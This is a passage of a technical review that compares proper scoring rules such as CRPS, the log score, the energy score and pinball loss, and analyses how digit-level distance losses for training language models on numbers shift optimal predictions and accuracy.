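Here *P* is the predictive distribution, and the exponent β is between 0 and 2. The lists *X*, *X′* and *y* each contain one value for each quantity. With one quantity and β = 1, the score is the CRPS. In the example, with β = 1, the forecast that the programs are both fast or both slow scores 7.07, and the forecast that exactly one is slow scores 12.93. The name comes from the score's resemblance to formulas for potential energy in physics.

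The energy score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2, but it depends on the units. If one quantity is a time in milliseconds and the other a price in dollars, converting the time to seconds makes errors in time count for much less. Anyone who uses the score for different kinds of quantities has to decide how to scale them.

### Quantiles and ranges

Forecasters often state a few quantiles instead of a whole distribution. The usual score for a quantile is the pinball loss, which Tyralis and Papacharalampous trace to work by Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett in 1978. If *q* is the predicted quantile at level α, the loss is

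α(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y is below q

If a model predicts a 90% chance that a program will finish within 500 milliseconds, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 when the program takes 520 milliseconds and 0.1 × 20 = 2 when it takes 480. Raising the predicted time by one millisecond lowers the loss by 0.9 if the program takes longer and raises it by 0.1 if it takes less time. These effects balance when the program is nine times as likely to finish by the predicted time as to exceed it, which defines the 90% quantile. For the 50% quantile, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction is the median.

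Matheson and Winkler used the same loss under another name, the newsboy problem, in which a seller must choose how many papers to order when unsold copies and missed sales have different costs. They added up this loss over all quantile levels to get another family of scores for distributions. Weighting the levels equally gives the CRPS again, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Forecast A, for example, has an average pinball loss of 0.2025 and a CRPS of 0.405. If a model states many evenly spaced quantiles, doubling their average pinball loss therefore approximates its CRPS.

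The interval score grades a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. For a central range from *l* to *u* with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the range, or 0 if y is inside)

A 90% range has α = 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds 2/α = 20 to the score. The range "between 400 and 520 milliseconds, with 90% confidence" scores 120 if the program takes 449 milliseconds and 120 + 20 × 10 = 320 if it takes 530. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses, here at levels 0.05 and 0.95. It is proper for the same reason as the pinball loss. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

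Gneiting and Raftery also show why checking coverage and average width is not enough. They simulated a series in which the uncertainty about the next value depended on the current one, and compared, across 100,000 forecasts, three ways of making 95% ranges.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Long-run range, the same every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
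| Narrowest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method with the narrowest ranges on average got them by shrinking the range to a single point when the next value was most uncertain. This didn't show in its overall coverage, because its ranges were wide enough to make up for the misses when the value was easier to predict. The true quantiles still got a better interval score, because that score penalises each miss according to its size.

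### Kernel scores

The ranked probability score, the CRPS and the energy score are all versions of one formula:

S(P, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′)

The function *h* measures how different two values are. Setting *h* to the number of categories between them gives the ranked probability score, the absolute difference gives the CRPS, and the straight-line distance raised to the power β gives the energy score. Statisticians call scores of this form kernel scores. The quadratic score is also one, with *h* equal to 2 for any two different categories. Because *h* is the same for every wrong answer, this score gives no credit for a near miss. The log score is not a kernel score, as Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) note in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*. The pinball loss at a single level and the interval score are not kernel scores either, but averaging the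 pinball loss over all levels produces one.

Some choices of *h* give improper scores. Suppose *h* is the cube of the distance and the quantity is certain to be 50. An honest report scores 0. For a report that gives 49 and 51 equal probability, the average cubed distance is 1 between a draw and the outcome and 4 between two independent draws. That report scores 1 − 4/2 = −1, a lower and therefore better score.

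The general condition follows from the excess expected score. Let *d*(*x*) be the reported probability of *x* minus its true probability. These differences add up to zero, and the excess is

−½ Σ Σ d(x) d(x′) h(x, x′)

where the sums run over all pairs of values. The score is proper if this is never negative for any two distributions, and strictly proper if it is zero only when every *d*(*x*) is zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give an equivalent geometric condition. A proper kernel score assigns each distribution a point in some space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, and the excess is the squared distance between the points for the true and reported distributions. The score is strictly proper if no two distributions share a point.

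The CRPS represents each distribution by a different point, its cumulative distribution function. If *h* is the squared distance, the formula simplifies to the squared error of the predicted mean. All distributions with the same mean then share a point, so the score is proper but doesn't penalize a wrong spread. The exponent in the energy score therefore has to be below 2.

Many other choices of *h* are strictly proper. Some level off at large distances, but someone has to choose the distance at which this happens, which isn't necessary with the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, apart from a constant factor, the CRPS is the only kernel score for single numbers that stays the same when the forecast and outcome shift together and doubles when both are doubled.

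Even under a strictly proper score, the penalty for a wrong distribution can be tiny. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be any even number from 400 to 598, and a model spreads its probability evenly over the odd numbers from 401 to 599. The model gives every possible value a probability of zero, so its log score is infinite. But its cumulative probabilities are never off by more than 0.01, and its expected CRPS is only 0.01 above the minimum. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that when there are infinitely many possible values, every kernel score whose *h* is bounded gives some very different distributions almost the same expected score.

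## Choosing between the log score and a distance-sensitive score

Because the log score, the CRPS and the energy score are all strictly proper, the choice between them matters only for imperfect forecasts. Strictly proper scores can rank two such forecasts in opposite orders (Du, 2020, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*), so choosing a score means deciding which errors are worse.

### The case for counting distance

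Small errors usually do less harm than large ones. If a scheduler reserves 449 milliseconds for a program, a run of 452 milliseconds disrupts the schedule only a little, while a run of 900 disrupts it a lot. This holds only if the number measures something. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, contrast temperatures with lottery numbers. If the winning number is 10, a ticket with 9 is no closer than a ticket with 49. Text contains many numerals like this, including phone numbers and invoice numbers, and a distance-sensitive loss on all of them would reward the model for getting close even where closeness is meaningless.

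The CRPS also measures how well a forecast serves people who have to make decisions. Suppose many users run the program with different time budgets. Each can pay a cost *c* to avoid an overrun, which would otherwise cost 1. A user who trusts the model pays whenever the stated chance of an overrun, *p*, is above *c*. If all values of *c* from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average loss is

p²/2 if the program stays within the budget, and p²/2 + (1 − p) = (1 − p)²/2 + ½ if it overruns

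Apart from the ½, which doesn't depend on the forecast, this is half the Brier score. Summing over all budgets gives half the CRPS, so a model with a lower CRPS saves these users money on average. The argument assumes that all budgets and all costs are equally common. Someone with a single budget of 520 milliseconds needs a good forecast only at that threshold.

The log score also penalizes surprises heavily. It is infinite if a model gives the observed value a probability of zero, and a probability of one in a billion scores 20.7 nats, nine times the penalty for a probability of 0.10. A language model's own probabilities are rarely exactly zero, but estimates from its samples often are. If none of 100 sampled answers equals the true value, the estimated probability is zero and the log score is infinite, while the CRPS of the same samples is finite.

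Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, compare how fast the log score and CRPS penalties grow with the size of the miss. For a bell-curve forecast, the log score grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. But for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, both scores grow in proportion to the miss.

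Du thinks that forecasters who state a zero deserve the infinite penalty, because they have said that something improbable is impossible. An insurer who believed such a forecast would charge nothing for cover. On this view, forecasters should replace their zeros with small probabilities. That is good advice for someone who chooses the probabilities, but it doesn't help much when the zero comes from a small sample. The score then depends largely on the replacement, since using 0.00001 instead of 0.001 adds 4.6 nats to the penalty.

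### Bernardo's theorem and the case for a local score

Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, state Bernardo's theorem for a finite set of possible values, such as the numbers from 000 to 999. Suppose there are more than two values, and the score depends only on the value *x* that occurred and the probability *p* that the forecast gave it. The score is then proper only if it has the form

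a(x) − λ ln p

with λ above zero. The term *a*(*x*) is the same for every forecast, so comparisons between forecasts depend only on the log score.

It is easy to see why if the score is the same smooth function *s*(*p*) for every value. Honesty can be the best policy only if moving a sliver of probability from one value to another leaves the expected score unchanged. For two values with true probabilities *p* and *r*, this requires

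p s′(p) = r s′(r)

With three or more possible values, one can have probability 0.2 while another has any probability below 0.8. The product *p s*′(*p*) must therefore be the same for all probabilities below 0.8, and replacing 0.2 with smaller probabilities extends this to every probability below 1. Only a multiple of ln *p*, plus a constant, has this property. With two possible values, the probabilities are always *p* and 1 − *p*, so the product only has to match within each such pair, and other scores, such as the Brier score, also satisfy this.

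Some statisticians define "local" more broadly. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) studies scores that may also use the slope and curvature of the predicted density at the observed value. Several of these scores are proper, but none gives credit for probability a few milliseconds away from the observed value.

The theorem doesn't settle whether a score should be local. Du accepts this and argues for locality partly on the grounds that the log score is easy to interpret. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and an average advantage of one bit means that a model typically gave the observed values twice the probability that its rival did. The advantage can also be interpreted as the growth of a gambler's fortune. If she spreads all her money over the possible outcomes in proportion to the better-scoring model's probabilities, at odds set by the other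 model's, a one-bit advantage doubles her fortune, on average, with each bet.

Du finds no comparably direct meaning in the CRPS, because its expected value depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Considering users with different budgets does give the CRPS such a meaning, as long as they resemble the real users. Du also acknowledges that anyone who can specify the actual losses from errors should use those losses instead of a general-purpose score.

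Du also argues that the CRPS can give a model a better score when a less likely outcome occurs. Suppose a model gives 0 a probability of 0.45, 50 a probability of 0.10 and 100 a probability of 0.45. If 50 occurs, its cumulative probability is off by 0.45 at 100 thresholds, and the CRPS, which sums the squared errors, is 20.25. If 0 occurs, it is off by 0.55 at 50 thresholds and by 0.45 at the other 50, and the CRPS is 25.25. Lower is better, so the model scores better when 50 occurs, even though it gave 0 four and a half times the probability. Du shows that any forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, however little probability it put there. A forecast can also score worse than one that gave the actual outcome no probability. If 0 occurs, a forecast of 20 with certainty scores 20, which is better than the model's 25.25.

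The reply is that propriety compares the expected scores of different forecasts, not the scores of one forecast under different outcomes. If the three probabilities are correct, reporting them gives an expected CRPS of 0.9 × 25.25 + 0.1 × 20.25 = 24.75. Reporting "50 for certain" gives 45, "20 for certain" gives 48, and no report gives less than 24.75. Forecasters can't exploit the better score at 50 because they don't control the outcome.

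This reply is weaker when a model can't represent the truth. Suppose the answer is always 50, and training can only slide the three-part shape along the number line. The CRPS is lowest with the shape centred on 50, which puts a probability of only 0.10 on the right answer. The log score is lowest with one of the large peaks on 50, for example with 0.45 on 50, 0.10 on 100 and 0.45 on 150. Du describes a similar case with two peaks and regards it as a failure of the CRPS. But the forecast in this example has a mean of 100, twice the true value, so it is worse for someone adding up a budget, even though it is better for someone who needs the exact answer.

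Du also shows that the CRPS is sensitive to distance in a narrower sense than people often assume. Moving probability closer to the outcome is sure to improve the score only if the probability stays on the same side of the outcome. If the outcome is 50, a forecast of "42 for certain" scores 8, while equal chances of 40 and 60 score 5 (lower is better), although both of those values are farther from 50 than 42 is.

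### A dispute about football forecasts

Football forecasters have argued over the same choice. Constantinou and Fenton hold that home win, draw and away win form an ordered scale, because a team leading by one goal draws if it concedes one goal and loses if it concedes two. They invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and decided which forecast deserved the better score. The ranked probability score rated the forecast they chose higher in all five matches, and none of the scores used in earlier football studies did so in all five.

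In the match that Constantinou and Fenton call the most controversial, the home team wins. Forecast A gave home win, draw and away win probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and forecast B gave 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. Constantinou and Fenton prefer A because it would have been more useful to a gambler who bet that the home team wouldn't lose. A also has the better ranked probability score (0.253 against 0.325, where lower is better), but B has the better log score (0.60 against 0.69, where lower is again better).

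Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that a single result can't show which forecast was better. In another of the invented matches, one forecast gives a home win a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.9. The home team wins, but if the true probability was 0.9, the second forecast was exactly right. Wheatcroft also thinks that a gambler who bets on whether the away team will win should grade the forecasts on that question alone. The objection about single results is sound, but it also counts against Du's example, because Du judges the CRPS by how it scores forecasts on single outcomes.

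Wheatcroft then tested how reliably each score identifies the better forecaster. One simulation used betting odds from 39,343 real matches, converted to probabilities. For each simulated match, Wheatcroft drew a result from one set of probabilities. One forecaster knew these probabilities, and the other used a similar set from a different match. The log score picked the better-informed forecaster more often than the Brier score or the ranked probability score did. The ranked probability score did worst when the two forecasters' probabilities were most alike.

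Statistical theory predicts such an advantage, because comparing total log scores amounts to comparing likelihoods, and the likelihood ratio is the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions. But one of the forecasters in these simulations was always perfect. Developers have to compare two imperfect forecasters, which Wheatcroft leaves to future work. The simulations are a good reason to use the log score for detecting small departures from a correct distribution, but they don't show which of two wrong distributions is more useful.

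### Overconfidence and excess caution

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare imperfect forecasts by asking whether a score penalises a forecast more for being too narrow or too wide by the same factor. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has the right centre but possibly the wrong width. Its expected score then exceeds the best possible one by the following amounts.

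| Stated standard deviation | True coverage of the 90% range | Excess CRPS | Excess log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 0.117 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.469 | 0.92 |

The CRPS penalizes stating double the true standard deviation exactly twice as much as stating half of it, whereas the log score penalizes stating half two and a half times as much as stating double. Complete certainty adds only 0.234 to the CRPS, the same as stating a standard deviation 2.8 times the true one, but it makes the log score infinite.

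The factor of two follows from two properties of the CRPS. First, its excess is the squared gap between the cumulative curves of the forecast and the truth, so swapping the two doesn't change it. Stating 2 when the truth is 1 therefore gives the same excess as stating 1 when the truth is 2. Second, the CRPS doubles when all distances double, so this excess is twice the excess from stating 0.5 when the truth is 1.

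Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS and the energy score favour the narrow forecast for any distribution shape, as long as the forecast and the true distribution differ only by a scale factor. The log score favours the wide forecast for most common shapes, including the normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. One exception is the Cauchy distribution, for which it treats the narrow and wide forecasts equally.

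The same tendency appears in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of US Covid-19 deaths by both scores. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked 2 places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. They also examined temperature extremes from 30 climate models. When they made each overly wide distribution too narrow by the same factor, the average excess CRPS fell for all 30 models. When they made each overly narrow distribution too wide by the same factor, the average excess log score fell for all 30.

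This matters for language models, whose stated ranges are often too narrow. The best coverage that Hobor and colleagues found was 44% for 95% ranges. If the errors of a model with that coverage followed a bell curve around the right centre, its stated standard deviation would be about 0.3 times the correct one. That would add 3.9 nats to the log score but only 0.10 to the CRPS, or 18% of the best possible CRPS. The CRPS still rewards such a model for widening its ranges, since the correct width scores best. But when a developer has to choose between two flawed models, the CRPS penalises overconfidence less than the log score does.

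Neither score necessarily leads to overconfidence when the true spread is uncertain. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and the model can only state a single bell curve. The best standard deviation to state is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. Both are above 1, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2, but the CRPS rewards much less caution.

### Units and scale

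The CRPS is in the same unit as the predicted quantity, so it is easy to interpret for one quantity but hard to average over several. Suppose a model predicts percentages with a true standard deviation of 2 points and costs with a true standard deviation of $2,000. The best possible expected CRPS is 1.13 for the percentages and 1,128 for the costs. In an average of these scores, doubling the CRPS of the percentage forecasts has about the same effect as raising the CRPS of the cost forecasts by 0.1%.

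A few large-scale quantities can dominate the average CRPS even when every quantity has the same unit. Bolin and Wallin modelled the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm, and leaving out the 20 or so segments with the highest predicted counts halved the average CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues point out that if two forecasters make identical forecasts, but one skips the quantities with the largest scale, that forecaster gets a better average CRPS.

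The extra weight is sometimes right. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where treating all counties equally would give each person in a small county more influence than each person in a large one. Similarly, a firm that wants an accurate invoice total should care more about errors on its largest invoices.

Comparisons by log score don't depend on the unit. Converting milliseconds to seconds changes both models' densities by the same factor, which cancels when one log score is subtracted from the other. Du shows that this holds for any smooth one-to-one transformation, and that such a transformation can reverse rankings by CRPS. For example, wind power depends on the cube of wind speed. If the wind speed turns out to be 10, a prediction of 11.5 scores better than a prediction of 8, with errors of 1.5 and 2. After cubing, the outcome is 1,000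 and the predictions are 1,521 and 512, so the prediction of 8 scores better, with an error of 488 against 521.

Forecasters often adjust for scale by dividing a forecast's score by the score of a reference forecast. Tyralis and Papacharalampous warn that the resulting skill scores need not be proper. The reference's score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives less weight to outcomes that the reference predicted badly. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of past values, keeps the score proper, but someone has to choose a sensible constant for each kind of quantity.

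Another remedy is to compute the CRPS on the logarithm of the quantity. The score remains strictly proper, because the cumulative probabilities stay the same and only the spacing of the thresholds changes. Errors then count as ratios, so predicting 90 instead of 100 receives the same penalty as predicting 900,000 instead of a million. However, predicting 1 instead of 2 also becomes as serious as being wrong by a factor of two about a budget. Zero and negative values are another problem, because they have no logarithm. Adding 1 to a count first avoids zeros but changes how small counts compare.

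Taking logarithms also makes the penalty larger for a low guess than for a high guess that misses by the same amount. If the true value is 100, the penalty is 0.69 for a prediction of 50 and 0.41 for a prediction of 150. Taking logarithms is equivalent to giving each threshold *t* a weight of 1/*t* in the CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can penalize high and low guesses equally both when they miss by the same amount and when they miss by the same factor.

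Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS, which divides the average miss by the forecast's own spread. With lower scores better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast, as before. Without the logarithm, a forecaster could reduce the penalty by making the forecast wider. Changing the unit adds the same constant to every forecast's score, so it doesn't affect comparisons. In simulations of a series whose variability kept changing, the scaled CRPS chose the correct model about as often as the log score did, and the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse. The scaled version is also stricter about overconfidence. In the bell-curve example, stating half the true standard deviation costs 0.23 and stating double costs 0.14, which reverses the order under the ordinary CRPS.

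A drawback of the scaled CRPS is that it can't be used to grade a single number, because the spread is then zero. It also fails if all samples from a forecast are equal, which is a serious problem for language models that tend to repeat one answer. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm and adjusting the rest of the formula so that the score stays proper. The result depends on the constant, and they leave open how to choose it.

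### Rare and extreme values

The CRPS squares errors in probability, so it is not very sensitive to small probabilities of extreme values. Suppose a program takes 500 milliseconds in 99% of runs and 5,000 in the other 1%. A forecast with these probabilities has an expected CRPS of 44.55, and a forecast of 500 with certainty has one of 45, only 1% worse. Even when a run takes 5,000 milliseconds, the first forecast scores 4,410 and the second 4,500. The log score clearly separates forecasts that give the slow runs different small probabilities. When a slow run occurs, the penalty is 4.6 nats for a model that gave it a probability of 1%, and 13.8 for one that gave it one in a million.

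Differences in scale make extremes even harder to compare. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) repeats Bolin and Wallin's warning for forecasts of extreme rainfall at different locations.

The usual remedy is the weighting of thresholds that Matheson and Winkler suggested. A developer who worries about slow runs could count every threshold above 1,000 milliseconds ten times. The total remains proper, and strictly proper if every threshold has some weight. Buchweitz and colleagues note that the log score doesn't allow this kind of weighting. If the developer multiplied the log score by ten whenever a run took more than 1,000 milliseconds, the best report for a true risk of 1% would be

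10 × 0.01 / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 9.2%

Threshold weights avoid this distortion, but the score still squares the error in probability at each threshold. A model that ignores a 1% risk therefore loses only a hundredth as much there as one that ignores a 10% risk. A developer who cares most about rare overruns should also check the log score, even when training on a weighted CRPS.

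## Adding distance to the loss on each digit

The easiest way to make training account for distance is to keep cross-entropy and add a term at each digit that is smaller when the model puts its probability on digits close to the correct one. This requires no change to the model and, in most versions, hardly slows training. Since 2024, several research groups have published such terms and reported more correct answers in arithmetic, word problems and clock reading. They have paid less attention to how the terms affect a model when its uncertainty is justified.

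If the next digit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, given the information available to the model, average cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns exactly these probabilities. If adding the distance term moves the minimum to other probabilities, the resulting loss is improper.

### Squared error and expected distance

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, proposed the Number Token Loss (NTL) in two forms. If *y* is the correct digit and *q*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to digit *j*, the squared-error form compares *y* with the model's mean digit:

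(y − Σ j qⱼ)²

The other form uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, counting how much probability moves and how far. When one digit is correct, all the probability has to move there, so the distance is

Σ qⱼ |j − y|

By default, Zausinger and colleagues multiply either term by 0.3 and add it to cross-entropy. They prefer the Wasserstein form because the squared-error form can be zero for a wrong prediction. If the correct digit is 4 and the model gives the digits 0 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the mean digit is 4, so the squared error is zero, but the Wasserstein term is 4.

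When the digit is uncertain, however, the squared-error form is safer. Its average is lowest when the model's mean digit matches the true mean, which is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 in the test. The term is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and adding it to cross-entropy makes the total strictly proper.

The Wasserstein term is the expected distance between the model's digit and the correct one. In the test, a digit of 0 is 3.6 away from the correct digit on average, and a digit of 9 is 5.4 away. The term is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on 0, the median. If the model gives 0 a probability of *q*, the total loss at the default weight is

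−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) + 0.3 [3.6q + 5.4(1 − q)]

which is lowest at *q* = 0.71. In a later comparison of digit losses, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, used a weight of 2 for this term because it gave the best accuracy in two trial settings. At that weight, the best report is 0.91.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is zero only if they are the same, but training compares the model with one outcome at a time. The average distance to single outcomes is not the distance to their distribution. The term is the CRPS without the part that subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the model. Restoring that part would give the ranked probability score for the ten digits, which is strictly proper.

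Adding distance to the loss could skew the last digit of ordinary predictions toward the middle digits. If a program might take anywhere from 400 to 500 milliseconds, the last digit of its running time is about equally likely to be any of the ten. With a weight of 0.3 on the distance term, the loss is lowest when the model gives 4 and 5 a probability of 12.5% each and 0 and 9 only 7% each. At a weight of 2, 4 and 5 get 25% each and 0 and 9 get 2% each, so half of the model's sampled numbers would end in 4 or 5.

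*Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* builds on the same expected distance in its numerical token integrity loss (NTIL). It gives earlier digits more weight, by a factor of 1.2 per place, so the digits of a three-digit number have weights of 1.44, 1.2 and 1. (Their place values are 100, 10 and 1.) It also assembles a complete number *X* from approximately the likeliest digit in each position, and compares it with the correct number *Y* through two further terms:

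|X − Y| / max(X, Y) and ln [max(X, Y) / min(X, Y)]

These terms are added because cross-entropy can favour the more distant of two wrong predictions. If the target is 0.98, a prediction of 1.98 gets more digits right than 1.01 does, although it is much farther away. But the terms can mismeasure distance in supervised training, where the model predicts each digit from the correct earlier digits, not its own. Suppose the correct number is 500 and the model would have written 499. Its most likely first digit is 4, but its next two digits follow the correct 5 and are probably zeros. *X* is then 400, and the loss treats an error of 1 as an error of 100.

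### Soft targets

Another approach changes the target. Gaussian cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues used in drug design, replaces the single correct digit with a bell curve around it:

target for digit j ∝ exp(−(j − y)² / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.5, the value that both Zausinger and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues use, a correct digit of 5 becomes a target of 79% for 5 and 11% each for 4 and 6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match this smoothed target. Even a model that could predict 555 perfectly would therefore do best by giving it a probability of only 49% and putting 21% on numbers beginning with 4 or 6, which are about 100 away. Zausinger and colleagues object that this smoothing is fabricated, since the label has no such uncertainty.

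In *Teaching Metric Distance to Autoregressive Multimodal Foundational Models*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) add a soft target, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary cross-entropy. Their loss, DIST², makes the target for each digit proportional to exp(−d/τ), where *d* is its distance from the correct digit and τ controls how widely the target spreads. With squared distance and τ = 1, the target for a correct 5 is 56% for 5 and 21% each for 4 and 6. This biases predictions toward nearby digits, but the small weight limits the bias. The loss is lowest when the prediction mixes the true probabilities and the soft target in a ratio of 10 to 1, so a digit that is certainly 5 is given a probability of 96%. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited data and computing power, this bias may remove any advantage over cross-entropy.

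### A kernel score and a loss without distance

Zuo and colleagues' own loss, smooth maximum mean discrepancy (SMMD), counts distance without moving the optimum. Let *r*ⱼ be the model's probability for digit *j*, minus 1 if *j* is correct. The main term is

Σ Σ K(i, j) rᵢ rⱼ, with K(i, j) = exp(−(i − j)² / 8)

If the model is certain of a wrong digit, this term is 0.24 when the digit is off by one, 1.91 when it is off by five and 2.00 when it is off by nine. The term is a strictly proper kernel score.

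SMMD also has a smoothness term, which penalizes differences between the *r* values of nearby digits:

½ Σ Σ K(i, j) (rᵢ − rⱼ)²

This term is strictly proper too, but it penalises near misses more than distant ones. If the correct digit is 4, the penalty after scaling is 1.14 for certainty about 5 and 0.71 for certainty about 9, because 4 and 5 are neighbours with opposite errors. The combined penalty from the two terms is still smaller for the near miss, at 1.38 for 5 and 2.63 for 9.

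Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, abandon distance between digits. Their Digit Entropy Loss adds the term

Σ qⱼ Bⱼ

to cross-entropy. *B*ⱼ is the loss on a separate yes-or-no question, "is *j* the correct digit?", and the model's raw output for that digit supplies the answer. For a wrong digit, *B*ⱼ shrinks as the raw output falls, so the pressure eases once the digit is unlikely. The Wasserstein term keeps charging the same price per unit of probability. Because *B*ⱼ depends on raw outputs as well as probabilities, the added term isn't strictly a scoring rule, but its effect on the optimum is tiny.

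The table gives the report that minimises each total loss in the test.

| Loss | Weight of added term | Best report for 0 (truth 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | none | 0.60 |
| NTL, squared error | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| NTL, Wasserstein | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| NTL, Wasserstein | 2 | 0.91 |
| NTIL, distance term on the first of three digits | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian cross-entropy | replaces cross-entropy | 0.53 |
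| DIST² | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| SMMD | 3 | 0.60 |
| Digit Entropy Loss | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The distortion also depends on how far apart the likely digits are. If the digit were 4 or 5 instead of 0 or 9, the Wasserstein term at a weight of 0.3 would move the best report only from 0.60 to 0.61.

### Accuracy and error size

Zausinger and colleagues trained T5, an older Google language model, on more than 25 million mathematics questions. On new questions of the same kinds, it gave the exact answer 64% of the time when trained with cross-entropy, 72% with the squared-error term and 75% with the Wasserstein term. On harder questions than those in training, the figures were 37%, 43% and 43%. In a smaller arithmetic experiment, the Wasserstein term cut the mean absolute error from 2.15 to 0.91, and Gaussian cross-entropy cut it to 0.95. Combining the two gave the lowest error on the kinds of question used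 in training (0.76) but the highest on harder ones (66.7, against 61.9 for cross-entropy).

One of their tasks, predicting how funny readers found a joke, does involve real uncertainty. On this task, the Wasserstein term reduced the root mean squared error from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same as for a network output trained directly on squared error. An improper term can easily reduce this error because it pushes the model towards a central guess. A developer could also get a more central guess without changing the loss, by averaging several samples from the ordinary model.

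NTIL helped most with reading the time from pictures of clocks, where four models improved by 3 to 11 percentage points over cross-entropy and Yi-VL's average error fell from 57 minutes to 27. In arithmetic, five language models gained between 0 and 2.6 points. Expected distance without NTIL's additions often did no better than cross-entropy.

The results for DIST² fit the idea that distance helps most when data are scarce. Chung and colleagues trained a model to control a robot arm by writing coordinates and angles. On the harder of two test levels, DIST² raised accuracy from 46.2% to 51.5% with 1,000 training examples, but only from 84.6% to 86.1% with 100,000. They also trained a model to predict people's ratings of chatbot answers, and DIST² raised its accuracy in picking the better of two answers from 75% to 85%.

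Zuo and colleagues compared several of these losses on models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. Accuracy with SMMD was 2 to 3 points higher than with cross-entropy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and about 2 points higher on arithmetic. On clock tasks, it rose from 46% to 74% for one model and from 82% to 98% for another. The Wasserstein form of NTL was less reliable, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 55.7% to 48.1% for Llama 3 and from 67.8% to 64.1% for SmolLM3. Both models have single tokens for numbers up to 999, so one wrong token can be off by hundreds. Zausinger and colleagues had warned that tokens for large numbers can destabilise training, and recommended one token per digit.

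### How much of the gain comes from distance

A loss that counts distance also trains the model harder on digits in general, which alone could improve accuracy. Zuo and colleagues tested this by replacing the true similarities between digits in SMMD's main term. A random kernel used similarities unrelated to the digits' values. A shuffled kernel kept the usual pattern of similarities but assigned the values to the wrong digits, so that 3 might count as close to 8. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

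| Task | Cross-entropy | Random kernel | Shuffled kernel | True distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock reading | 46.4 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| GSM8K | 55.0 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 68.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| Arithmetic | 51.8 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Questions about charts | 71.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from true numerical closeness, because the true distances score best in every row. On clock reading, however, the shuffled kernel achieved 97% of the gain, and the remaining 0.6 points amount to nine of the 1,440 test images. The result for the smoothness term also suggests that little of the gain on clocks comes from distance. Used without the main term, it reached 75.1%, slightly more than the complete loss, even though it penalizes near misses more than distant ones. Distance accounts for a larger share of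 the gains on GSM8K and arithmetic, but those gains are small.

Chung and colleagues ran a similar check by asking a small Llama model to infer a straight line from three points and predict another point on it. The mean absolute error was 0.113 with cross-entropy and 0.092 with DIST². When they replaced the distance-based target with ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a little probability without regard to distance, the error was 0.099. Label smoothing therefore achieved two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining difference of 0.007, which they describe as wide, is less than half the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.016.

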